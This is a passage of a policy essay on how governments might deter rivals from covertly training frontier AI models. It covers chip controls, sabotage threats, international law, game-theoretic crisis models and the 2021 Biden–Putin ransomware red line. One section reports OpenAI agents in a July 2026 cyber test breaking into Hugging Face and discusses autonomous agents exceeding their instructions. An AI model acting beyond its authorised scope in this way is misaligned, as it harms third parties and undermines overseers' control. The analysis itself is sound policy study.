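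They also describe how easily buyers can evade the existing controls. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review of more than fifty tender documents found at least eleven Chinese bodies seeking restricted chips through cloud services. They cite estimates that Western control over key supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. According to a note at the end of their article, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing these figures, and they edited it. Taken literally, a five-year half-life would reduce a penalty of 60 to 30 by 2031. A threat to cut off chips is therefore likely to weaken over time.

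A threat of sabotage is more believable than a threat of bombing, since governments already hack each other and can deny it afterwards. Making the threat publicly makes the sabotage harder to deny. If the programme continues undisturbed, observers may conclude that the government was bluffing, even if its hackers tried and failed.

An armed attack on a data centre would be a plausible threat against a small state with no powerful allies. The threat would work against China or the United States only if they believed that the government making it would risk nuclear war over a building whose purpose it might have misunderstood. A leader who sincerely feared a rival's decisive strategic advantage might still take that risk, so the threat would be most credible from a leader whose judgement others had most reason to worry about.

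### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that a threat to use force is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that publicly promises to bomb undeclared data centres could therefore break the Charter even if no one has built one yet.

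The Charter's ban on force has two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, but China, Russia and the United States can each veto a resolution. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also use force just before an attack that is clearly about to happen. The usual test comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels. Daniel Webster later wrote, as American secretary of state, that such an act required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Any response must also be necessary and proportionate.

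Training a model falls far short of this test unless the state is also about to use the model in an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance through AI can be considered an act of war, and that threatening to sabotage such a project is self-defence. This is a reasonable description of how a frightened government might think, but it is weak as law because it would let a state attack on the basis of a forecast. It would also be an odd doctrine for Washington to adopt while American companies lead the field, since China could use the same argument to justify attacking them.

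The law on sabotage is less settled. Most governments agree that the UN Charter applies to cyberattacks, and many look at an attack's effects to decide whether it counts as force. An attack that blew up a power station probably would. Lawyers would disagree more about one that ruined an AI model but left the data centre intact. International law does not ban peacetime espionage outright, although nearly every country punishes it under its own laws.

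A state may also take countermeasures, which means breaking one of its own obligations to make another state stop breaking international law. Secretly training a frontier model is not unlawful today, but a treaty that required states to declare large training runs would change this. A breach of that treaty could justify milder cyber operations or the suspension of some trade commitments, but not bombing, because countermeasures may not involve force.

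Governments have much more freedom to restrict exports. They can generally block chip sales without claiming that the buyer has broken the law, and trade agreements usually contain exceptions for national security. China has disputed the United States' use of these exceptions at the World Trade Organization, but losing a trade case is a much smaller problem than being accused of aggression.

### Revealing a secret capability

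A government that wants a rival to believe it can sabotage a hidden site has to decide whether to show how, because doing so could let the rival fix the weakness. In a 2020 article, the American political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argued that revealing a clandestine military capability makes more sense if the state has other ways to achieve the same effect, and if the rival would find it difficult to respond.

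Suppose a government has three independent ways to disable a site, each with a 50 per cent chance of working. Together they give it an 87.5 per cent chance of success. If it reveals one and the rival blocks it, the chance falls to 75 per cent, which may be worth accepting in order to be believed. If the government has only one method, and the rival blocks it once it is revealed, the chance falls from 50 per cent to zero.

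The same problem arises when a government tries to deter rivals with AI. Lonergan points out that secrecy and the opacity of AI systems make it hard to impress a rival by displaying them. A military can show its strength by flying a bomber past a border, but a photograph of a server reveals little about the targeting system running on it. Demonstrating the system in enough detail to impress a rival might also show that rival how to deceive it.

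A government could reveal an old method that it no longer needs, or show what it can do without explaining how. It could also rely on its reputation. After Stuxnet, Iran did not need a demonstration to believe that foreign agencies could damage its equipment. But a reputation built on old operations may not convince a rival that has since improved its security, and the government cannot remove that doubt without revealing something about its capabilities. Disclosure weakens the threat of a chip embargo less. A rival that knows the penalty can stockpile chips, but that knowledge does not enable it to replace the foreign factories.

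## Could a stated response make war more likely in a crisis?

A threat can frighten a rival into giving up a hidden AI programme, but it can also frighten the rival into attacking first. Suppose two states are in a crisis over such a programme. A state that strikes first loses 50, through the fighting and the anger of other countries. A state that waits while the other strikes loses 80. If neither strikes, neither loses anything. If a state puts the chance that the other will attack at p, waiting costs it 80p on average, so it does better to strike once

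80p > 50, or p > 0.625

At p = 0.4, the expected loss from waiting is 32 and the state waits. If the other government then issues an ultimatum that raises p to 0.7, the expected loss rises to 56 and the state strikes, although its aims haven't changed. A believable promise not to attack that lowers p from 0.7 to 0.4 leads the state to wait instead.

Each side also has to estimate how likely the other thinks an attack is. Suppose neither knows how much striking first would cost the other, and thinks anything from 20 to 70 equally likely. If both put the chance of attack at 70 per cent, each would strike if its own cost were below 56, which has a 72 per cent probability. When each works this out, its estimate rises to 72 per cent, and repeating the reasoning takes it to 75, 80, 88 and finally 100. If both start at 60 per cent instead, the same reasoning lowers their estimates to 56, 50, 39,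 23 and then zero. The tipping point is two-thirds, and when estimates are near it, a single badly worded speech could change the outcome.

The example assumes that striking first protects a state from the worst of the other's attack. Bombing a data centre doesn't do that, because the other side's missiles still work. James Fearon, whose theory of audience costs was discussed earlier, doubts that AI will make a nuclear first strike much more protective. He writes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nobody could test a disarming strike in advance, and that the defender could use decoys or move its launchers at random. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis or the opening days of a war. He also suggests that if both sides suspect hackers have got into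 their military systems, both may hesitate to start a complicated operation, which would be mildly good for peace unless only one side could hack the other.

### How a specific commitment can destabilise

Suppose a government has promised to bomb any undeclared site where a training run passes a certain size. As the run approaches that size, the rival's leaders can work out roughly when the bombers will come. They may stop, as the government hopes. But if they cannot stop without humiliation, they must hide the project, finish it or attack before then.

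A milder penalty can also create a deadline. In the summer of 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan had perhaps two years' supply, less if it went to war, and its navy argued for fighting while it still had fuel. Karl Mueller of RAND, in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, uses Japan's attack that December as an example of a state starting a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. He thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the AI race. A chip embargo would probably cause less desperation than an oil embargo, since a country that can't get new chips can keep using its old ones.

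The promise also puts the government that made it under pressure to respond. Suppose a justified response would leave the government 30 points better off and a mistaken one would leave it 70 points worse off. It should respond only if it is more than 70 per cent sure. But if the president would lose 25 points by doing nothing, because he gave his word, he does better to respond once he is more than 45 per cent sure. The warning sign described earlier, which was right 47 per cent of the time, would now be enough. This pressure depends on voters or allies hearing about the warning, but warnings tend to leak in a crisis.

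The rival may also try to finish before anyone can act. In an earlier example, shortening a secret project from a year to six months cut the chance of discovery from 70 to 45 per cent. A rival that finishes early can announce the result, and the government must then either punish the rival or accept the result. Bombing the site would then achieve little, because copies of the finished model could be anywhere.

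The rival may instead protect its sites better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that large AI projects may become very hard to hack or sabotage, partly because AI systems could find and fix their weaknesses. A government that wanted to stop such a project would then have only missiles left, without the lower steps on the MAIM ladder of responses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this situation dangerously unstable. A threat of sabotage could bring it about by giving the rival a reason to spend money on security.

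### How ambiguity can destabilise

A government that doesn't know what its rival will do may assume the worst. Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door crisis simulation with American and Chinese teams. The American team thought it was signalling restraint, but the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. If an attempt to reassure can be misread this way, a deliberately vague warning seems even more likely to be misread.

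With AI, this adds to uncertainty about the technology itself. Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how capable their rivals' systems are. She suggests that a faster, more transparent race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage disagrees, because racing gives companies and countries reasons to cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being transparent, and a country racing for a decisive advantage has good reason to keep its progress secret.

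A rival may also cross an unclear line by accident. A private AI company could do this before its own government knew there was a problem. The government that drew the line would then have to decide whether the crossing was a challenge or a mistake, and the company's government might not know which it was.

Finally, a rival may test how much the other side will tolerate. If each small test has a 5 per cent chance of starting a confrontation, ten tests have about a 40 per cent chance of starting at least one. If the other side ignores the first few, the rival may conclude that it will ignore the rest, and be surprised when it reacts. Mueller notes that over the past decade American and Russian leaders have often failed to carry out specific threats, so rivals may test clearly stated limits too.

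The two kinds of statement carry different risks, and the safer one depends on the crisis.

| Situation | Safer statement for avoiding war | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides can quickly see whether someone has crossed the line | Specific | They are less likely to argue about the facts |
| The response is mild and reversible | Specific | The government can correct a mistake |
| Companies might cross the line without realising | Specific about the trigger | Their government can tell them where to stop |
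| The rival already expects the worst | Specific, especially about what the government will not do | The rival has less to fear |
| The rival is already close to the line and cannot easily stop | Ambiguous | It has no date by which it must act |
| The evidence is doubtful and the response violent | Ambiguous about the response | The government has time to check |

A crisis over a covert programme could easily fit several rows of the table. For example, Washington might need to be clear because China expects the worst from it, but also cautious about its response because its evidence about a Chinese site is weak.

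### Why a feared advantage can lead to war

Mueller thinks the AI race is most likely to cause war through a preventive attack. A state expecting to fall behind might attack, and so might a state that had reached AGI and wanted to keep its lead.

A state about to become much stronger cannot easily commit to behaving well afterwards. Suppose China has 50 and would be left with 40 after a war with the United States today. If it waits instead, it will be left with 5 if the United States gains a decisive strategic advantage and exploits it, and will keep its 50 otherwise. If China puts the chance of being left with 5 at q, waiting leaves it with 50 − 45q on average. This falls below 40 when q passes about 22 per cent, so China might fight even if it thought the United States would probably never harm it.

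Both 40 and 5 are debatable. If a war between nuclear powers would leave China with only 10, China would fight only if q were above 89 per cent. If, as Fearon expects, China's nuclear weapons would still protect it from the worst, an exploited American advantage might leave it with 30 instead of 5. The threshold would then be 50 per cent, assuming war would still leave China with 40.

However, leaders act on their beliefs about such figures, and those beliefs could be wrong. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might not want to attack at all. They might prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private laboratory.

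Patell and Guest note that researchers differ widely on how likely a preventive war over AI is. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, treats the risk as dependent on several variables. That seems more sensible than assuming that every expected shift in power leads to war, since power has shifted between countries many times without one, including during China's rise since 1980.

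### How could the United States bind itself?

If Chinese leaders expect the United States to gain a decisive advantage while they hold back, an American threat gives them little reason to stop and some reason to strike early.

The promise not to threaten other states' survival, which Patell and Guest call restraint, is meant to change this. They point out that an adversary would have three separate doubts: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one to destroy other states' independence.

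Suppose China puts these chances at 50, 70 and 80 per cent, each assuming the one before. Their product is 28 per cent, above the 22 per cent at which China would fight in the first example. If American assurances lowered the last figure from 80 to 60 per cent, the product would fall to 21 per cent and China would wait. But if China were certain of the first two, the assurances would have to lower the last figure to below 22 per cent.

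They give two reasons why ordinary promises may fail. First, AI could weaken the penalty for breaking a promise. A $100 billion bond would be an impressive guarantee today, but it might mean little to a country that AI had made far richer. Second, intentions change. A president who means the promise will eventually leave office, and even the same president might change his mind once he had overwhelming power.

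Patell and Guest therefore look at ways to make domination difficult or impossible, as well as costly. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the instructions that govern AI models, building hardware that prevents certain capabilities, and changing the rules on war powers and on who may use AI inside government. They consider some ideas, such as systems that automatically degrade, much more speculative.

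Instructions for a model would be the easiest of these to write and rewrite, so they would probably reassure China only if it could check them. A law requiring Congress to approve certain uses of AI would be harder to reverse, although China might doubt that Congress would refuse. Promises would also have to cover private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo program mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

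Some Americans would object to giving a rival any assurance. Patell and Guest reply that assurances are meant to protect the United States from a preventive war, which would hurt the country badly even if it won. They add that during the Cold War the United States sometimes chose nuclear forces that favoured stability over the ability to win.

Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments will trust actions over words. Racing aggressively makes reassurance harder, but slowing down won't necessarily help much. He thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as both sides behave well. Selling a rival chips in monthly batches would fit this better than making a single large concession, which the rival could take before cheating.

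Mazarr, who proposed the mutual promise not to attack AI progress discussed earlier, would start with dangers that both countries fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that other countries can judge its intentions by its behaviour. He objects to MAIM partly on historical grounds. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first, whereas MAIM relies on a constant threat of early attack for stability.

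Hendrycks and his co-authors might answer that sabotaging a data centre is much less serious than a nuclear strike. That is true of the first steps on their escalation ladder, but less so of the higher ones.

### Riding out an attack

The AGI Rideout strategy, proposed by Frelinger and Mueller at RAND, relies on being able to survive bad outcomes rather than on threats to prevent them. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons that a rival might suddenly acquire. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Its priority is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep American options open afterwards, rather than to win the AI race or slow it.

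The first-strike example shows why this could help. If resilience reduced the harm to a state from being struck from 80 to 60, the state would strike first only if it thought the chance of attack was above 83 per cent. If each side could also be sure of hitting back, and this raised the harm to a state that struck first from 50 to 70, striking first would always be worse than waiting, because the harm from waiting could be at most 60.

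Resilience is expensive, however, and a country has to pay for it before it knows whether anyone will attack. In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists measures including concealment, active defences, stronger buildings and spare capacity. He accepts that an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains, perhaps a power line or a group of senior engineers. But most of these measures do not threaten anyone, so they are easier to combine with assurance than bombers or hackers are.

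Mazarr also wants to hide and disperse parts of the American AI industry so that no single attack could destroy it. To a Chinese analyst, a hidden American data centre would look like a covert programme. Washington could hardly threaten to punish undeclared sites abroad while building its own for protection. It could instead declare its sites' locations and build duplicates as protection, although that would cost more.

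Protecting data centres also conflicts directly with MAIM, under which countries would leave them exposed so that rivals could disable a dangerous project. Mueller observes that a country cannot maximise both protection, to deter attacks, and vulnerability, to reassure others.

### Is deterrence riskier than racing?

The risk that threats will cause a war needs to be weighed against what might happen without them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose racing to AGI and see some value in deterrence because it could buy time to make AI safer, but they also describe how it might lead to nuclear war. A state could wrongly believe that a rival was training its most advanced system in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work. The state might then fire missiles at the data centre to show that its threats were real.

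Deterrence also works only if everyone important knows about the threat and takes it seriously, and in a large government there may always be somebody who hasn't heard of it. It would probably also be temporary, because better algorithms would gradually reduce the need for large data centres.

Racing could also lead to nuclear war. Autonomous weapons could do great damage without clearly crossing a nuclear red line, until the other side used force to stop them. If AI helped a country find its rival's submarines and missiles, or the rival merely believed it had, the rival would have to treat unclear signs of attack more seriously. Military decisions could become too fast for leaders to telephone each other. A race would also leave less time to negotiate about these risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say which course is more likely to cause nuclear escalation, and nobody has the evidence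 to say.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race as a game. In the usual version, two states score 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0, so each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not achieve dominance. With these scores, a state that is certain its rival will hold back gains nothing by racing.

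But a state can never be certain what its rival will do. With these figures, if there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 2.7 on average and racing is worth 2.8. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, and argue that a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If the chance that the rival races is 10 per cent when the state holds back but 50 per cent when it races, racing is worth only 2.0, compared with 2.7 for holding back. The case against racing therefore depends heavily on whether each side can see and believe the other's restraint, which covert programmes make difficult.

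Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Root finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) that shared dangers such as misuse or loss of control could create conditions for cooperation when the model includes them. The results of all such work depend a good deal on the payoffs the author chooses.

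### What games can show

No government has yet faced this kind of crisis, so researchers have used a game to study it. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game about whether competitors in the AI race would attack each other's AI industries. It was designed to explore when players might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND calls what it has learned from early plays "initial observations and hypotheses", so the game does not yet provide an estimate of how likely such attacks are.

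*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes another set of RAND exercises, seven two-hour games run between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acting as American policymakers faced a Chinese campaign that exploited public anger about AI and then moved on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. They struggled to work out who was responsible, and to decide on a response, in time for it to be useful. Protest, foreign propaganda, hacking and sabotage were hard to tell apart. A public promise to retaliate would have put the players under more pressure without making the culprit any easier to identify.

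The scenario had already settled what China would do, so the games provide little evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to an American threat. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise that Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues have studied, has players on both sides, representing governments and AI companies. The study draws on the experience of the people who ran the games and describes AI races as destabilising. In MIRI's two tabletop exercises, mentioned earlier, players sabotaged each other's projects. But players in a game about an AI race may race because they think that is the point of the game.

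The small number of games is a further problem. If nobody started a war in any of seven games, that result would still be consistent with a chance of war as high as 35 per cent per game, even if the games were independent. That figure would also apply only to the games, where players' families are not in danger as they could be in a real crisis.

Computers can play many more war games than people can, but a game's design can still affect the result. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players represent two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Earlier research had led League and Dawson to expect escalation, but the players avoided war, even in a second round in which one side had new tactical nuclear weapons. The players chose their own aims in both rounds, which may have made peace easier.

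Games are probably most useful for finding problems that planners have overlooked. CNAS (2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's development of AGI. Officials who took part might discover that they disagree about what would count as proof, and it would be better to learn this before making a public threat.

### When an accident looks like an attack

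In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A victim might mistake a break-in like this for a military operation. If the agents had broken into a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing would have had little reason to guess that they were taking part in a test.

Washington might not have been able to explain it either. A company may need days to discover that its AI agents are responsible for an attack. Until then, an American president could truthfully deny knowing about it, and a suspicious rival might not believe him.

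A specific commitment could be dangerous in a crisis. A government that has promised to retaliate for any AI-directed attack on its infrastructure may feel obliged to act before it knows whether anyone ordered the attack. If nobody did, the situation resembles the false alarms discussed earlier, except that the attack is real.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for such incidents in September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that both have taken part in a dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might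 malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might be unable to tell whether the other government intended the attack.

Jiang proposes explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems, along with protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, because otherwise both could use the phrase while allowing very different levels of autonomy. For instance, one government might require an officer to approve every attack, while the other might require only that an officer be able to switch the system off.

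These proposals would limit what both sides allow their own systems to do, so they offer some assurance as well as a warning. But a rule about who may start an attack does not by itself stop an AI agent from breaking into a system without anyone's permission. The rule would need technical controls to enforce it, and each country would have to trust that the other's controls worked.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, separate from the official channel that the two governments are setting up. He fears that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake this for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over a hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating.

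The existing military hotline between the United States and China may be too slow for a crisis. Chinese officials refused American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to the Americans until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which can take days or longer. An automated cyberattack might leave only minutes to respond. The hotline would be more useful if officers had permission in advance to give one simple message, such as "we did not order this and we are looking into it".

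A rival might not believe even a prompt denial, since a government that had ordered an attack would also deny it. Blaming an AI agent will become a more believable excuse if real accidents become common. A government that had not ordered the attack could support its denial by shutting down the agents at once and sharing their activity logs. But the logs might reveal how its best models work, so in a crisis over secret AI it might prefer to withhold them.

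## How could a statement combine commitment and ambiguity?

In a crisis over a covert programme, a government may need to be definite about one thing and vague about another, and it can do both in one statement. To compare five such statements, suppose the government had adopted each one two years before its analysts found the undeclared site in the remote province. The analysts are still only about 60 per cent sure that engineers there are training a frontier model.

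### A clear trigger and an unspecified response

A government could say, "If a state trains a frontier model at a site it hides from others, we will respond." The rival's officials would then know which act to avoid, and that they could put things right by declaring the site. Because the statement doesn't specify the penalty, they couldn't prepare for it. The Western commitment to West Berlin worked in much the same way.

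The government has promised to do something, but a diplomatic protest would count. If the head of government only sends a note about the site, he has technically kept his word, and the rival will expect another note next time. He also has to decide whether 60 per cent confidence that the training is happening is enough to act on, because the statement is worded as if the training were a known fact. Better wording might be "if our intelligence agencies conclude that a state is training", although the rival would then ask how sure the agencies have to be.

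The rival can also declare the building as a commercial data centre and keep quiet about what runs there. The government could say in advance that a false declaration counts as hiding, but it would still need evidence of what the computers are doing.

### Vague in public, precise in private

The government publicly expresses "the gravest concern" about secret bids for dominance through AI. Its envoy privately tells the rival's leaders that a training run above a certain size at an undeclared site would end all chip sales. The leaders then know the trigger and the response, and can comply without appearing to give way.

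A government that makes a promise to a rival in private binds itself to very little, because its voters never hear the promise. If it broke the promise, it would lose some credibility with that rival, and this loss matters more if the two expect to exchange many such messages.

An envoy may also soften the message, and the official who hears it may not want to take bad news to his leader. A written note avoids some of these problems, but the rival can publish it. If the government waits until it has found the site, the rival may infer the discovery from even a general message. The government would do better to send the same note to several governments well before it suspects any of them.

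### The list that Biden gave Putin

President Biden tried something like this in Geneva on 16 June 2021. A month earlier, criminals living in Russia had attacked Colonial Pipeline with ransomware, which locks a victim's data until someone pays. The pipeline supplies nearly half the fuel used on the American East Coast. Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors, from energy to water, that hackers should leave alone. He wanted Putin to restrain criminals in Russia as well as the Russian state's own hackers.

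The list is an imperfect test of a private line, because Biden told reporters about it the same evening and a published presidential directive already named the sectors. According to the White House (2021) transcript, he said the United States would "respond with cyber" if Russia violated these norms. Later in the same press conference, he denied that he had made threats or said anything like "if you do that, then we'll do this". So it remained unclear how he had described the consequences to Putin.

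Officials then explained what he had meant. One told Reuters that the proposal covered "destructive" hacking, not ordinary espionage. The next day Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, spoke of "disruptions". *"Cyber disruption," ransomware, and critical infrastructure* (2021), on Duke University's Lawfire blog, noted that the pipeline attack had disrupted a great deal without physically destroying anything. It also called the promise to respond "with cyber" puzzling, because American military doctrine allows other kinds of response to a cyberattack. Within about a day, Moscow had heard three descriptions of the trigger and two accounts of whether there was a threat.

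Fox News' *Biden apologizes for snapping at reporter* reported that some experts and members of Congress asked whether Russia could now attack anything not on the list. The Lawfire article rejected that concern because the 16 sectors cover so much. But a red line that protects so many organisations is also hard to defend everywhere. Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Cyber Red Line Is Prime for Putin Challenge, Experts Say* (2021) reported that Russia was almost sure to test it.

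Less than three weeks after the summit, the Russia-based group REvil attacked the software company Kaseya, affecting hundreds of businesses. Biden telephoned Putin and said that the United States would take "any necessary action", wording that covered more than a cyber response. REvil temporarily disappeared from the internet a few days later, according to *The Biden Administration Cracks Down on Ransomware* (2022), published by the American Society of International Law.

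In September another group, BlackMatter, attacked an Iowa grain cooperative and demanded $5.9 million. Food and agriculture were on the list, but BlackMatter told Bloomberg News that the cooperative produced too little to count as critical (Insurance Journal, 2021). Biden's line was ambiguous enough for a criminal gang to dispute what it covered.

American officials disagreed about whether the warning had worked. That September the FBI's deputy director, Paul Abbate, saw "no indication" that Russia had acted against the gangs, CBS News reported. In November the national cyber director, Chris Inglis, described a "discernible decrease" in attacks but said it was too soon to know why, according to The Washington Times (2021). He thought the criminals might be avoiding attention for a while.

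In January 2022 Russia arrested 14 alleged members of REvil and said it had acted at American request. Many experts thought Moscow was trying to ease tension over the troops it had massed near Ukraine, Krebs on Security (2022) reported. A senior American official said Washington believed the arrests had nothing to do with Ukraine, according to Axios' *U.S. confirms Russia arrested REvil ransomware hackers* (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, so there was little time to see whether the cooperation would last.

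By December 2021 no later attack had matched the consequences of those in the spring and early summer, according to SecurityWeek. But in addition to the US warning, American military hackers had hijacked traffic to REvil's website, the Treasury had imposed sanctions on two cryptocurrency exchanges, and prosecutors had charged two suspected REvil members. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, told SecurityWeek that the lull "could have just been a fluke". He doubted that Russia could fine-tune the behaviour of criminals it did not fully control.

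A joint American, British and Australian advisory, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre, allows a rough comparison between the three countries. After American authorities disrupted ransomware groups in mid-2021, the FBI saw some of them shift from large American targets to medium-sized ones to attract less attention. In Australia and Britain, attackers kept targeting organisations of all sizes. This suggests that American pressure had some effect, but the effect of Biden's list can't be separated from that of the operations against the gangs. Russian criminals also continued their attacks, and the US Treasury's financial crimes unit linked about three-quarters of the ransomware incidents it recorded from July to December 2021 to Russian actors, according to Nextgov's *Russia Linked to Nearly 75% of Late 2021 Ransomware Attacks, Per Analysis* (2022).

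A private warning about covert AI would be even harder to assess. Ransomware gangs reveal their attacks because they want money, but a rival has no such reason to reveal a hidden training site. If no activity were visible after the warning, the government would not know whether the rival had complied or had hidden its work better.

### Mild steps fixed, severe ones left open

A government can publish its first few steps and keep the rest to itself. For example, it might give the rival 14 days to explain a suspicious site and another 30 to admit inspectors. If the rival refused, chip sales would stop 30 days later. The government would say only that it had not ruled out more severe measures.

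The rival learns the minimum consequences it will face and how it can end the process at each stage. The government has committed itself to steps it can reverse, which is appropriate when the evidence is 60 per cent convincing. It can ask about the site in the remote province without accusing anyone, and a truthful rival can answer.

But these steps take 74 days, so a training run with ten weeks left would finish four days before the sanctions start. The government could suspend chip deliveries on the first day and release them once it had a satisfactory answer, though this would also hurt the owners of innocent sites. The timetable would still depend on officials to start it, and American presidents showed with Pakistan how long they can avoid certifying something inconvenient. A rival that can withstand the sanctions may also accept them and build anyway, assuming the severe steps will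 never come.

### A threat paired with a promise

The government could say, "We will end chip sales to any state that trains a frontier model at a hidden site. We will not add restrictions on a state that declares its sites and lets inspectors check them." The second sentence gives the rival a reason to comply, but it limits what the government can do about AI it merely dislikes. If inspectors found an enormous but declared training run in the remote province, the government could not add restrictions on chip sales.

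The promised reward should depend on inspection. In the earlier calculation, the rival would gain 100 from a successful programme and lose 60 from a response, and it abstained once d × r, the chance of both detection and response, passed 0.625. Suppose that compliance now brings it an extra 20 in trade. If the rival must admit inspectors first, and they would find the programme, it cannot cheat and still collect the 20, so the threshold falls to 0.5. If it only has to say that it is complying, it can cheat and collect the 20 until it is caught, so the threshold falls only to about 0.56. With the chance of detection, d, at 0.7, the rival would abstain once it put r, the chance of a response after detection, above 71 per cent with inspections or 79 per cent without them, compared with 89 per cent under the original threat.

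A government could easily break a promise to hold export controls steady for reasons unrelated to the rival's behaviour, because chip manufacturers, allies and legislators all want a say in those controls. Chinese officials who watched Washington tighten its chip limits three days before the Shenzhen summit might reasonably doubt that it would keep them steady for years. The government could promise something narrower, such as warning and consultation before any new limit, but that would be worth less to the rival.

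### A joint statement by allies

Suppose the United States, the Netherlands and Japan jointly announce that they will stop supplying chips and chip-making machines to any state that trains a frontier model at a hidden site. A rival would learn that it can't replace American goods with Dutch or Japanese ones. Each government would also have made a commitment to the other two.

The statement can be no more reliable than the three governments' agreement on the evidence. If each government has an independent 80 per cent chance of keeping its word, the chance that all three do so is 51 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it is 86 per cent, just below the 89 per cent that the opening example required. In practice their decisions would affect each other, so one early defection might lead the others to defect, and one firm government might encourage the others to keep their word.

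When Washington finds the site, it has to show its partners enough evidence to persuade them, which puts its intelligence sources at risk. Meanwhile, the rival will offer the most reluctant partner a good trade deal. The allies can reduce these problems by agreeing beforehand on who assesses the evidence and whether two governments may act without the third. They may have to accept weaker wording to get all three governments to sign.

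### A classified policy behind a short public one

Whichever design it chooses, a government can write a more detailed policy for its own officials than it publishes. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States first write a detailed and largely classified policy to guide its departments, then derive from it a short public posture that is less specific on purpose. The internal policy would set out which levels of response fit different hostile acts. The public version could make the red lines clear while keeping the response options and intelligence sources secret.

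The agenda drew on interviews and a workshop with people from industry, government and civil society, who rated a national deterrence strategy the most important of the priorities they considered. The strategy did not make their top ten for cost-effectiveness, a ranking that also took account of how hard each priority would be to carry out. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and two of them own shares in it. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper discloses that several recommendations, including those on auditing and security standards, could bring these companies business. It does not list the deterrence strategy among those recommendations. Reviewers at RAND received the disclosure before assessing the paper.

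Gekker and colleagues write about foreign states that steal or sabotage American AI, and they do not propose a response to a rival that secretly trains its own AI. Some of their reasoning still applies to such a rival. An internal policy would force the defence and trade ministries to settle their disagreement before anyone finds a secret site, and a government has good reason to conceal its sources in both situations.

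The case for a vague public warning is weaker for covert training than for model theft. Every intelligence service knows that an American company doesn't want its models stolen, so a vague warning leaves little doubt about which act is meant. But a ministry that builds a computing centre without announcing it may not know that another government objects. Theft also leaves evidence on the victim's computers and breaks the victim's laws, whereas a rival's secret training usually does neither.

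The classified policy could also leak. If a government hints publicly at severe consequences but the policy authorises only a protest, a rival that steals it will know that the hint was empty. The classified policy should therefore fill in details that the public statement leaves out, without contradicting it.

### Who may speak, and how to correct a mistake

The confusion after Geneva is a reason to publish one short text and declare it the only statement of the policy. The head of government and the foreign and defence ministers could repeat it. Everyone else, including the trade minister during negotiations, would refer questions to those three. The text also needs an agreed translation, particularly while Washington uses the term "SI" and Beijing uses "AI".

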